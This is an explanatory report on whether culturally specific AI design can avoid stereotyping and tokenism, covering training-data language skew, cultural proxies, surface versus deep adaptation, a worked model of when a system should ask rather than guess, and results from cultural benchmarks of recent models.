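# Cultural grounding in AI systems: whether culturally specific design can avoid stereotyping and tokenism

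## What cultural grounding means and how it can fail

Cultural grounding means designing an AI system so that its language, knowledge, assumptions and behaviour suit its users, in their own judgment. It ranges from translating a menu to rebuilding a health chatbot's advice around what its users believe about illness. Developers do this because a few countries produce most AI systems, but people almost everywhere use them.

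Cultural grounding can fail through stereotyping, which means applying a generalisation about a group to its members regardless of how they differ. It can also fail through tokenism, which means visibly including a group while changing little about how a system works or who makes decisions about it.

### One request, four replies

*Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they come from Japan and need help apologising to an older colleague for a mistake at work. We can consider four replies they might get.

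One reply is a brisk template for admitting the error, explaining the fix and moving on. It doesn't address the mention of Japan or the colleague's age. Another says that Japanese workplaces are hierarchical, so the user must bow deeply and apologise in the most formal language available, whoever the colleague is. A third adds a Japanese greeting and a line about cherry blossom to the template but leaves the advice unchanged.

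The reply that fits the person starts with questions about what happened, how the two usually talk, whether the apology will be spoken or written, and in which language. It then offers a draft whose politeness the user can adjust, and it brings in Japanese honorifics if the answers call for them.

The user said where they come from, but not where the office is or whether the colleague is also Japanese. A clerk in Osaka and an engineer in Toronto could send the same message. The stereotyped reply may be good advice for the clerk, which is partly why stereotyping is hard to catch. The reply will pass a test that checks whether advice suits the typical member of a group.

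### Where the lean towards English comes from

A large language model is a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). This first stage of training is called pre-training. Developers then train the model on sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers so that it responds helpfully, a stage called post-training or alignment. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* that bias can enter at either stage, through the knowledge a model picks up in pre-training or the preferences that alignment adds.

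A prompt is the text a person gives a model to respond to. Cultural prompting means telling a model to answer as, or for, a person of a named culture. Fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training on chosen examples. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models.

Much of the training text comes from the web. Common Crawl, which publishes a free archive of web pages, acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English. Model developers seem to increase English's share further. Most of them do not publish the language mix of their training text, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it by having models generate 100,000 passages each without a prompt and counting the languages in the output. English made up 43% of a Common Crawl sample, but 92% of the output of Llama 3.1,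 from the American company Meta, and 73% to 78% for two generations of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Japanese made up 4.2% of the web sample, but between 0.4% and 1.8% of the output of these models and Google's Gemma 3.

These estimates come from small versions of models that newer ones have since surpassed. The method reproduced the published figures for an older model, Llama 2, fairly well, but that check compared the ranking of languages, so it is weaker evidence for the exact percentages. In the same study, scores on translated mathematics and general-knowledge questions rose with the total computing effort used to train a model, while scores on questions about Japanese culture tracked the effort spent on Japanese text. The trend was loose, but it suggests that a model can get better at nearly everything in English and still learn little about how people live in Japan.

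Even within English, training data tends to favour American usage and content. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and searched for them in training data. American forms were more common in all six pre-training collections and all 21 post-training datasets they audited, and made up 76% of the matches in the post-training data. This matters well beyond Britain because schools, courts and newspapers in India, Nigeria and many other countries follow British conventions. The content of the English part of C4, a widely used web collection, skews heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

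Web text also underrepresents people with limited or no internet access, whom Mihalcea and colleagues put at 37% of the world's population. Their languages are often low-resource, meaning there is little digital text or speech to train a model on. The text that does exist can come from a narrow range of sources. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a training collection that spans 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half the documents came from Bible or Wikipedia sites. A model could learn grammar from these documents, but it probably wouldn't learn social conventions such as how to apologise to a colleague.

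Most models have a dominant language, most often English, which they handle best and fall back on. Many people, however, code-switch, moving between languages within a conversation or even a sentence. Many also speak a sociolect, the way of speaking of a social group, such as African American English, which a system can mishandle even when it classifies the speaker as an English user.

### What researchers measure when they study culture

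In this report, culture means the knowledge, values, habits and ways of speaking that people learn from the groups they belong to. People belong to several groups at once, based on region, religion, class, profession and age, and draw on them differently depending on the situation. No benchmark can capture all of this, so researchers measure stand-ins called cultural proxies, such as country, language, survey answers or food.

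*Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 90 papers on culture in language models and found that none explicitly defined culture. Their choice of dataset implied a definition. The survey divides the proxies these papers used for culture into demographic proxies, which pick out a group of people, and semantic proxies, which pick out a subject such as food, kinship or etiquette. A study of festivals in Indonesia uses both, with Indonesia as the demographic proxy and festivals as the semantic one. Region was the most common demographic proxy, used in 37 of 90 papers, followed closely by language, in 35. Caste hardly appeared, though it matters a great deal in India, which the survey attributes to researchers' reliance on Western debates about diversity.

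Proxies are reasonable tools, as Adilazuarda and colleagues argue, but readers go wrong when they treat a model's score on a proxy as a measure of how well it handles the culture. Correct answers to every question about Japanese office etiquette show only that a model can reproduce what someone wrote about Japanese offices. Anthropologists would call most such material thin description, meaning an outsider's report that people of a certain kind believe or do a certain thing. The stereotyped apology results from using such a report as an instruction. Thick description adds the situation and the people's own account of why they act as they do.

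### Surface and deep adaptation

Public health workers faced this problem decades before chatbots, when they tried to adapt leaflets and courses for communities beyond their original audience. *Cultural sensitivity in public health* (Resnicow and colleagues, 1999) proposed a distinction between surface structure and deep structure that the field still uses. Surface structure is a programme's observable features (its people, places, language, music, food and clothing). Deep structure is the cultural, social, historical, environmental and psychological forces that shape the behaviour the programme hopes to change. According to the paper, matching the surface structure makes people more willing to receive a message, while matching the deep structure makes the message matter to them.

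In AI, surface adaptation changes what is easily seen, such as language, names, pictures and examples. Deep adaptation changes a system's content or logic to fit a group's beliefs, explanations and circumstances. For a diabetes chatbot, replacing pasta with rice in the sample menu is a surface change. Finding out who buys and cooks the household's food, and building the advice around that person, is a deep change.

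Surface-level changes can help, since people cannot follow advice they cannot read, but they may have no effect on their own. *Cultural Adaptations of Healthcare Interventions*, a guide for practitioners, cites a synthesis of adapted mental health programmes for young people in which programmes with surface-level changes did about as well as the control groups.

Deeper adaptation is not always better, however. In *Adapting evidence-informed complex population health interventions for new contexts*, Movsisyan, Arnold and colleagues (2019) reviewed 35 sources of guidance on adaptation and noted that some heavily adapted programmes have failed in their new setting. One possible reason is that local changes removed the part that made the original programme effective. The experience behind this vocabulary is also narrow, since 28 of the 35 sources came from the United States, and most of those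 dealt with moving a programme between groups within that country.

Some researchers reserve "grounded" for a stronger idea than "adapted". Colby and Hecht (2013), in *Adapting School-Based Substance Use Prevention Curriculum*, state a principle of cultural grounding under which both knowledge of the group and cultural insiders should inform any change to a health message. In AI, *An Ubuntu-guided large language model framework for cognitive behavioral mental health dialogue* distinguishes adaptation, which modifies an existing treatment, from grounding, which develops a treatment from a community's own understanding, often with its leaders and members taking part. Under the definition of cultural grounding, the people who use the system therefore judge whether it fits, though how much say they get varies widely between projects.

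### Awareness, sensitivity and competence

The surface and deep distinction describes what a designer changes. Nejadgholi and colleagues describe what a finished system does, and they separate three abilities that researchers often run together:

- Cultural awareness: does the model know? It can give accurate facts about practices, norms and forms of address.
- Cultural sensitivity: how does it frame what it knows? Its first answer treats difference with respect and does not take one culture as the standard.
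- Cultural competence: can it adapt as the conversation develops? It revises its answers when the user reveals something new.

The researchers built this taxonomy from three established models of how people learn to deal with other cultures. They kept the parts that show up in language and left out motives and attitudes, such as curiosity, because nobody can observe them in a machine. For instance, one model has an early stage called minimization, in which a person plays down cultural difference. The chatbot equivalent would be writing that people in all cultures want the same things deep down.

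A system can do well on one ability and badly on the next. In the researchers' view, the statement that Japanese workplaces value formality is accurate enough as a fact but becomes a stereotype when a system presents it as a universal rule, regardless of region, generation or employer. In a starker example from Mihalcea and colleagues, an eleven-year-old Romanian boy asks an AI system for male role models, and it names the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu because he played a significant part in the country's history. That description of his role is accurate, but he is a terrible answer to the boy's question.

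It takes at least two turns of conversation to see whether a system is competent. Suppose the person writing the apology adds that the office is in Toronto and the colleague grew up there. A competent system will revise its draft, but one that has only stored facts about Japan will keep the honorifics.

Each ability therefore needs its own kind of test. Knowledge questions are enough to test awareness. For sensitivity, Nejadgholi and colleagues recommend single prompts, with experts in intercultural communication judging the tone and framing of the replies. Testing competence requires either longer conversations in which a cultural cue appears after the first answer or studies with real users. As its creators acknowledge, the taxonomy has a weakness because it draws on models of human ability that were developed around expatriates, students and professionals, and so describe an outsider coping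 with someone else's culture. The person asking about the apology may well be an insider who knows Japanese manners better than any chatbot and wants help with one awkward conversation.

### Whom each failure harms

Ignoring culture does damage of its own, and it is the reason to attempt grounding at all. Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson (2022), in *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence*, list five kinds of harm that follow when a system's built-in assumptions clash with the culture around it:

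| Harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Cultural barriers | An image system fails to recognise a woomera, an Australian spear thrower |
| Imposed classifications | Developers' own categories displace the ones local people use |
| Safety gaps | A content filter misses terms that are offensive in one culture only |
| Violated values | A model mixes sacred words with profane ones |
| Cultural erasure | An image generator draws a mosque whenever someone asks for Islam |

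The last of these can also come from a system designed to be culturally specific. Using a mosque to represent Islam reduces its history, politics and art to a caricature.

Stereotyping does the most harm to members of a group who do not fit the stereotype. The young employee at an informal Tokyo start-up, for example, gets a script that would embarrass both parties. Stereotyping also misleads outsiders, who cannot check what they read. Even careful people do it. In arguing for better evaluation, Mihalcea and colleagues imagine an educational tool that fails in Indian villages because its makers measured individual achievement in a "collectivist society" that values group work. Their warning about Western metrics is sound, but they attribute one trait to more than a billion people.

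Tokenism harms users by raising an expectation that the system does not meet. Someone who sees clothes, names and greetings from their own culture on the screen may reasonably assume that the advice also takes their culture into account. Tokenism also harms the wider group, because an organisation that can point to these features has less reason to pay for deeper work or to give anyone from the community a say.

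Symbolic language support is the linguistic version of the same failure. A system offers or displays a language, but useful interaction still happens in the dominant language. For example, the menu may be in Wolof while the useful answers are in French or English. Bilingual users can switch with a small delay, but people who speak only the displayed language, often the ones the developer claimed to add it for, can't use the service.

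### What each kind of evidence can answer

Whether designers can avoid these failures is partly a conceptual question and partly an empirical one, and no single method covers both. Many studies test models, but Adilazuarda and colleagues found that studies of systems in use in particular cultural settings were "conspicuously absent" from the language-technology literature they surveyed. Much of the evidence about real use comes from other fields.

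A person may like a chatbot that talks like a neighbour and then follow its bad advice. Researchers who study users therefore need to measure liking separately from reliance, which is how far a user acts on a system's advice, and from calibrated trust, which means following the advice when it is right and resisting it when it is wrong.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
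|---|---|---|
| Conceptual argument | Examine what designing for a culture commits a designer to | Does being specific about a group imply stereotyping it? |
| Tests of models | Put set questions to a model and score the output | What does the model get wrong about a group, and how does it frame it? |
| Experiments on adapting models | Change the prompt, the training or the data, then test again | Does the change help, and does it make anything worse? |
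| Studies of language choice | Record which languages people and systems use | Do people get useful help in the language on offer? |
| Experiments with users | Give people different versions of a system | Do they like, trust or rely on the adapted version more, and should they? |
| Outcome trials | Follow people's health, learning or behaviour over time | Does adaptation leave people better off? |
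| Work with communities | Interview people, design with them or hand over control | What do they count as a good fit, and who gets to decide? |

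## The conceptual argument over specificity and stereotyping

To fit a system to a group, a designer has to believe something about the group, and the belief will be wrong about some of its members. This gives rise to a simple argument against culturally specific design:

- Useful adaptation relies on generalisations about a group.
- Any such generalisation misdescribes some of the group's members.
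- Applying it to those members is stereotyping.
- Therefore, useful adaptation stereotypes.

If the argument is sound, a designer can only choose whom to misdescribe. Each premise holds in many cases but not all.

### Testing the premises

Some generalisations about a country are true of everyone in it. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) uses the example of driving. About two-thirds of countries drive on the right and one-third on the left, but within each country everyone keeps to the same side. A chatbot that tells a visitor to drive on the left in Kenya isn't stereotyping Kenyans. Currencies and emergency numbers are uniform in much the same way, but most of what people call culture varies more within a country. For example, "Japanese employees apologise formally" describes a tendency, and it would be wrong about employees at an informal Tokyo start-up.

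Adaptation needs a generalisation when a system knows nothing about a user beyond a country or a language. Saha and colleagues accept this and treat culture as a starting guess, which the system replaces as it learns about the person. A system can also adapt without guessing, as when a user picks Celsius in a settings menu. The menu's designer still made an assumption about people, but only that they differ in which temperature scale they use, which can be true of a group without being false of any member.

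Whether applying a generalisation amounts to stereotyping depends on what happens when it is wrong. A default that the user can easily correct leaves room for people to differ, so it is closer to an ordinary guess. However, the user has to notice the default before correcting it. Rice in a sample menu is easy to spot, but if a diabetes chatbot's advice relies on an unstated assumption that the user's mother-in-law does the cooking, the user may notice only that the advice never seems to help.

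### The case that the problem runs deeper

Some critics think that better defaults and settings menus don't address the main problem, which is that the cultural knowledge behind them is faulty. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) reviewed the limitations that researchers acknowledged in 57 papers on culture and language technology. Researchers used nationality as a proxy for culture in 36% of the papers. In 28%, they conceded that their proxies were too coarse to capture variation within a group, and in 14% they worried that they might be collecting stereotypes as cultural knowledge. Zhou and colleagues attribute these problems to two conflicting aims. Developers want systems that adapt to a culture but can also tell when adapting would be unwelcome.

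Zhou and colleagues' sharpest argument is that projects that search the web for cultural facts of the form "in group X, people widely accept Y" can only learn stereotypes. In the American Midwest, many people call a fizzy drink "pop", a habit that marks them as Midwesterners. Once other people notice the habit, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes a piece of folklore that can outlive it. Pittsburgh's unpretentious image, for example, comes from its past as an immigrant, working-class steel town, but many of its residents now work in hospitals and universities. Web searches for statements about a culture mostly find the folklore. The results show how the people who wrote the posts see the group, and they leave out whatever nobody thinks to mention.

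That conclusion is narrower than it sounds because it relies on the linguist William Labov's technical sense of "stereotype", a way of speaking that people comment on. A stereotype in this sense can be accurate, and Zhou and colleagues agree that the datasets still have uses. The argument also doesn't cover records of what people do, such as transcripts of real apologies. But it gives developers a good reason not to treat a mined statement as a fact about a particular user.

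In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) object more generally that more data cannot fully capture a culture. They liken culture to a fractal, a shape that shows new detail at every magnification. Indonesia, for example, contains many business cultures, and each of those contains firms, generations and trades with their own habits. They also object that developers gather "cultural data", train on it and score the result without ever stating what a culturally fitting answer would look like, which reduces a practice that people keep changing to a fixed list.

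*Taming Cultural Fractals*, a shorter essay by Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh published by the National University of Singapore, proposes narrowing the target to, for example, Indonesian business culture or Vietnamese family dynamics, with average human competence as the standard. But "Vietnamese family dynamics" still generalises about tens of millions of households, and the fractal objection applies to it as much as to "Vietnam". The essay's comparison with maps offers a better defence. Every flat map distorts the globe, yet a map can be good enough for a particular journey. Infinite detail is a problem for a system that claims to represent a culture, but a system with one job needs only the details that affect that job.

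### Thick description and situated practice

One reply to the dilemma is to describe situations instead of groups. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made thick description famous with the example of a twitch and a wink. The eyelid moves the same way in both, so a thin description would record the same event twice. A thick description would explain that the twitch was involuntary and the wink was a signal, and would include who the signal was for and what it was about. Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, give the classic case of the Kula ring, in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous water in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A ledger of the trades would not explain why the islanders made them, because the objects were symbols of achievement and standing, much like sports trophies.

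Orlowski and colleagues apply this idea to AI and propose three conditions for cultural alignment. The model must represent a suitably limited cultural context, be able to produce answers with layers of cultural meaning ("thick outputs"), and base each answer on the context and intent in the user's prompt. They infer that alignment exists only in single interactions, because it is users who find an answer meaningful or not. If they are right, nobody can certify a model as aligned with Vietnamese culture, though one can still check how often its answers suit particular Vietnamese users.

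This reply avoids the dilemma because it never attaches a trait to a person for belonging to a group. But it needs a lot of context, and a chatbot often gets a single line where an anthropologist may spend a year in a village. Kommers and colleagues are optimistic because language models can process verbal accounts on a scale that used to require reducing everything to numbers. Their position paper argues that this is possible but doesn't demonstrate it. A fluent model could also write a detailed interpretation that has nothing to do with the person asking, which would still be a stereotype. *Towards a Multidisciplinary Vision for Culturally Inclusive Generative AI* (Biega, Born and colleagues, 2025) describes a seminar where researchers disagreed over whether models mainly need more data or data with more context.

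A related reply treats culture as something people do together. Zhou and colleagues recount an exchange between two Latina high school students from rival gangs. Lupe asks in Spanish what Patricia is looking at, and Patricia retorts, mostly in English, that Lupe's Spanish isn't good enough to use on her. Lupe was using Spanish to claim a Mexican identity, and Patricia was disputing the claim. A user profile that reads "Latina, speaks Spanish" would fit both girls but leave out this dispute. Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, similarly argues for studying "communicative ecologies", meaning the institutions, scripts, media and communities through which people use a language.

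Zhou and colleagues doubt that current methods can model culture in this full sense, and for now they recommend the more modest goal of localisation. Developers would name the application and its audience, then decide which differences matter. A recipe app might offer local substitutes for ingredients. In a health chatbot, users' medical literacy may matter more than their nationality, and cautious questions may work better than cultural adaptation.

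### Meta-cultural competence

Saha and colleagues start from a practical worry. If any combination of region, religion, age, job and hobby can define a culture (one of their examples is dog lovers from Albuquerque), developers will never collect data on them all. Nearly everyone also belongs to at least one group that the data covers badly. What a system needs, they argue, is meta-cultural competence, the ability to notice that cultures vary and to learn about a new one from the user. It has three parts:

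- Variation awareness means representing the range of possible answers and roughly how likely each one is.
- Explication means telling the user what the system currently takes to be true and where its knowledge may run out.
- Negotiation means getting the missing information from the user with as few questions as possible.

The researchers suggest measuring variation awareness with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If the possible answers have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. It is 0 when one answer is certain and 1 when two answers are equally likely. For the side of the road on which people drive, with no country given, the probabilities are about two-thirds and one-third, so the entropy is about 0.92. Once someone names a country, it should fall to 0. A variation-aware model's answers should therefore have higher entropy before the prompt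 names a country than after. A model can show this pattern even if it gets some countries wrong.

The researchers tried the measure on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it 25 everyday questions, each without a country and then for China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States. Naming the country reduced the model's uncertainty on only 24% of questions for Iran and 48% for India and the United States. Average uncertainty fell only for the United States. The model did especially badly on colours, food and units of measurement, where it seemed to favour certain cultures' answers when no country was given. The researchers offer this as a demonstration, and 25 questions put to a model from 2024 can't show how current systems behave. They also didn't test explication or negotiation, the parts that would protect an individual from a wrong guess.

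### When to guess and when to ask

A chatbot that opened every conversation with ten questions about the user's background would be tiresome, and some of the questions would be intrusive. A hypothetical case with invented numbers shows what the decision to ask depends on.

Suppose a system can give everyone in a group either its standard answer or a cultural default. The default suits a share *p* of the group. It is better than the standard answer by *g* for the people it suits and worse by *l* for the rest. The average benefit of using the default is *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*, which is positive when *p* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*).

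Now suppose the system can ask first, which reduces each user's benefit by *c*, and then adapt only where the default fits. The average benefit becomes *pg* − *c*. Asking is better than adapting for everyone when *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*l*, the average loss that the question prevents. For asking to be better than the standard answer as well, *c* must also be less than *pg*.

The low-stakes case in the table below is a recipe assistant that switches to metric units. The high-stakes case is a chatbot that advises people on whether to take a job in another city and tells them by default to let their parents decide. This advice may help many users but be terrible for someone trying to get away from a violent father.

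| | Units in a recipe | Family's role in a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Share the default suits (*p*) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Gain when right (*g*) | 1 | 2 |
| Loss when wrong (*l*) | 1 | 20 |
| Cost of asking (*c*) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Share needed for adapting to beat the standard answer | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Average benefit of adapting for everyone | 0.8 | −2.4 |
| Average benefit of asking first | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The recipe assistant should use grams and let the occasional user object. The job adviser should ask, even if the default suited 95% of users. At 95%, adapting for everyone without asking would beat the standard answer, with an average benefit of 0.9, but asking would yield 1.4. Adapting without asking is better only when the default suits more than 97.5% of users.

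Asking about religion can be different, because in some places even answering a question about one's faith is risky. If that raised the harm from asking to 3 and the other high-stakes numbers stayed the same, asking would do more harm than good. The system should then give the standard answer and leave religion for the user to bring up.

The sums assume that one question settles the matter and that people answer it truthfully. They also score the standard answer as zero, as if it were neutral. But a standard answer written with Americans in mind is also a cultural default, and it may suit fewer of the group's users than the local one would. The results also depend heavily on *p*, which designers rarely know.

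### How much people differ within a country

Survey research gives a rough idea of *p* when the proxy is a country. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies of cultural values that used Geert Hofstede's framework. About 80% of the variation was within countries, and only about 20% was between them. The researchers suggest it may make more sense to talk about the cultures of professions and social classes. Colonial borders are part of the reason. Britain created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience, and tribal histories there often matter more than national institutions.

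They consider country a fair proxy for culture when people within each country are alike and differ from people in other countries. Shared schools, laws and media can produce that pattern, though migration and global media weaken it.

An 80/20 split gives a rough estimate of *p*. Suppose a value follows a bell curve within each country, and a fairly distinctive country is one standard deviation above the average of all countries. About 69% of its people will then be above the worldwide average, so a default based on the country's reputation would suit roughly seven in ten. By the rule above, that default is worth using only if a wrong guess does less than about 2.2 times as much harm as a right guess does good. Units of measurement would meet this condition, but the family advice would fall far short of it.

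The split also varies by subject. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, analysed answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. Country accounted for 31% of the variation in views on sexuality and 26% on religion, but only 9% on science and technology. Country is therefore most informative on some of the subjects where a wrong guess does the most harm, but even there it is a weak guide to what a particular user thinks. At 31%, the share of people on the expected side of the average in the bell-curve example rises only to about 75%. The importance people place on family hardly varied between countries, so a chatbot gains little by assuming that family matters more to users from one country than another.

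Other studies also find that countries overlap a great deal. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three large datasets and found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for a culture's shared outlook. In *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality*, a study of 67 countries, country explained between 4.4% and 12.3% of the variation in four moral measures. The researchers caution that their survey method probably inflated the differences between individuals. Careless or inconsistent answers do this in any such survey, so country probably explains somewhat more of the variation than these studies report.

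Everyday norms may be a better basis for defaults than values are. Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as arguing, flirting or eating, were in each of ten settings, such as a funeral or a job interview. They cite earlier research showing that people within a society generally agree about this, while societies can differ a lot. This fits the findings on values, since an employee can think office formality is silly and still know what the office expects. A system that describes a norm will therefore misdescribe fewer people than one that guesses their beliefs.

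Norms also change. In the 26 societies with comparable data from twenty years earlier, they had become more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. A list of etiquette compiled in 2003 would now be too strict in general and too lenient about that behaviour.

### People whom the default fits badly

For bicultural users, the same default can be right in one situation and wrong in another. Biega and colleagues summarise a talk by the computer scientist Alice Oh, who helped build a test of everyday cultural knowledge from native speakers' answers. Oh pointed out that a Korean contributor might draw on a Korean upbringing, years spent in the United States and a career in an international field. It isn't obvious which of these an answer represents. Zhou and colleagues cite research on Asian American high school students who put on a "foreign" accent, sometimes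 to accommodate an immigrant parent and sometimes to mock a classmate. For people like these, *p* is partly a share of occasions, so asking once and storing the answer won't be enough, and the system has to pick up on the situation each time.

Minorities within a country face a different problem, because the decision rule uses averages. If a default suits 90% of users, the same 10% may be poorly served in every conversation, and a good average will hide this. A designer could require that no identifiable group be worse off than under the standard answer. Checking this requires data on minorities, which is scarce. Bagheri Nezhad cites a survey of 105 cultural benchmarks, which found that they focus heavily on majority populations and national categories.

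The hardest cases are those in which a local norm restricts the person asking. Orlowski and colleagues note that developers measure cultural alignment with questions borrowed from values surveys, including whether men make better business executives than women. If a model is scored on closeness to the national average, it gains points for agreeing wherever most respondents agree. A woman in such a country might ask the model whether to apply for a promotion. The relevant figure is how many women in her position want advice that follows the norm, which a national survey doesn't measure. Even if most of them did, their preference would be a poor reason to talk her out of applying. A good answer can warn her about the attitudes she may meet and tell her about her legal rights without adopting those attitudes. Better cultural data would not have helped, because the survey data already described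 her society accurately. Someone has to decide which norms a system should act on and which it should only describe.

### When the dilemma holds

The dilemma is real when a system has to act on a group label alone. An image generator given the prompt "a Nigerian family" has to draw a particular family, and a radio station broadcasting a public health message can't ask its listeners about themselves. Designers can vary the output or narrow the audience, but some people will still get something that doesn't fit them. The dilemma is also hard to avoid when people within the group differ widely, mistakes have serious consequences, and asking is dangerous or unreliable. The standard answer is then often the safest choice, provided it isn't another culture's default.

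The argument has much less force when everyone in a place must follow a convention, when a wrong guess is easy to notice and correct, or when users can say what they want before the system acts on a guess. Most chatbot conversations meet the last condition, at least in principle. The person who wanted help apologising to an older colleague could have used one sentence to tell the chatbot where the office was and how the two of them usually talked.

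## Benchmarks and audits of models

A remark such as "my office is in Toronto" helps a chatbot only if its model has information about offices there and uses it. Researchers check this with benchmarks and audits. In an audit, they collect a large amount of ordinary output, such as stories, and look for patterns.

### Knowledge questions

In the simplest benchmark design, researchers gather facts about a country, turn them into questions and count how many of a model's answers match the answer key. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Is it appropriate to tip the driver in Japan?"

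A model that answers a question wrongly in the local language may lack the fact or may have misread the question. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) therefore tested 79 models on the same questions in the local language and in English translation. Native speakers checked the translations and judged whether each question required local knowledge.

Tests of general ability also contain cultural questions. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 28% of MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge benchmark, requires culturally sensitive knowledge, and that accounting for this can change model rankings.

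### Value surveys

A second design uses questions from values surveys, such as whether men make better executives than women. The model picks from the survey's answer options, often with cultural prompting, and its score is the distance between its answers and the average answers from a country.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave nearly the same answers for every country, close to the middle of almost every scale and far from the survey data. The distance between a model's answers and a country's survey data is a poor score on its own for such a model, because the model will look well aligned with any country near the average.

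A newer model did better on broad values. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) placed Claude Opus 4.8 on a map of national values based on the World Values Survey. The model's average distance from countries' real positions was 0.49 map units when the prompt didn't name the country and 0.18 when it did. But such maps are widely published, so a model may have learned where countries sit on them without learning much about how people live there.

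### Norms in everyday situations

Other tests describe a situation and ask whether the behaviour in it is acceptable. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against the 90-society survey of everyday norms. They named a society and a scenario, such as flirting at a job interview, and asked the models to predict the average rating that people there would give it.

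All four models made societies look too similar. The spread of their estimates across societies was 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, their estimates had a correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33 with the real ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write more about the cultural differences that shock them. None recovered the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic.

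When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth gave answers second closest to its US estimates. The answers were not especially close to the norms Americans reported in the survey. The models therefore seem to default to their own estimates of American norms, which are inaccurate.

On everyday norms, these models understated national differences, whereas people who worry about stereotyping might expect them to exaggerate. The models also often got the direction of the differences wrong, and telling them to differentiate more would not fix that.

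*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task by hiding the cultural problem inside an ordinary request. In one item, a user in Türkiye asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing a plan to throw away bread, which many people there consider disrespectful. The model passes if it points this out. Native speakers selected 20 such sensitivities for each of ten countries and five scenarios for each sensitivity. The table gives the percentage of relevant replies in which the model pointed out the problem.

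| Model and release date | Ten-country average | United States | India | Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 76.1 | 90 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 72.7 | 87 | 58 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 64.4 | 85 | 63 | 52 |
| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | 13.8 | 32 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 11.5 | 25 | 4 | 5 |

Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries, and most detected fewer than 15% of the problems in their own country. Language may partly explain the low scores for India and Türkiye, since the test used only one language per country and models did better on the non-European countries when prompted in English.

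Every scenario in this test involves a cultural sensitivity, so a model that warned users about everything would score well. A user in Istanbul who has thrown away bread for years may find a warning about it patronising. A fair test of stereotyping would also include people to whom the norm doesn't apply.

### Conversations

Multi-turn tests can include people who don't follow their group's norms. In *CCBENCH* (2026), a simulated person reveals their habits in a background conversation and then asks a health question. The benchmark takes its norms from cultural health profiles and randomly assigns each simulated person to follow or not follow each one. In an item of this kind, two users from the same Muslim community might ask when to take a tablet that needs food, after one has mentioned fasting during Ramadan and the other has mentioned a daily lunch with colleagues. A model that gives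 both of them advice about fasting has relied on the group label and ignored what the second user said.

This design tests the behaviour that would avoid stereotyping, but it uses simulated people. A language model plays the user and states the user's habits more or less as instructed, whereas a real patient may hint at them, contradict themselves or leave them out. *CultureConverse* (2026), which simulates requests for practical help in ten East and Southeast Asian regions, has the same limitation.

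### Whether the answers are stable

Value surveys assume that a model has settled views. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested this assumption on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models date from around 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the study's checks apply to any survey-style test.

The researchers asked each model 180 poll questions while changing details that shouldn't matter. They reversed the order of the answer options and asked for either an option's number or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the poll. Such a change could therefore move a model's answers further than a typical country lies from the international average.

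An indirect test gave similar results. The models judged job applicants' cover letters that the researchers had rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. The models' preferences depended on whether they compared two letters or rated each separately, and on whether they had to give reasons first.

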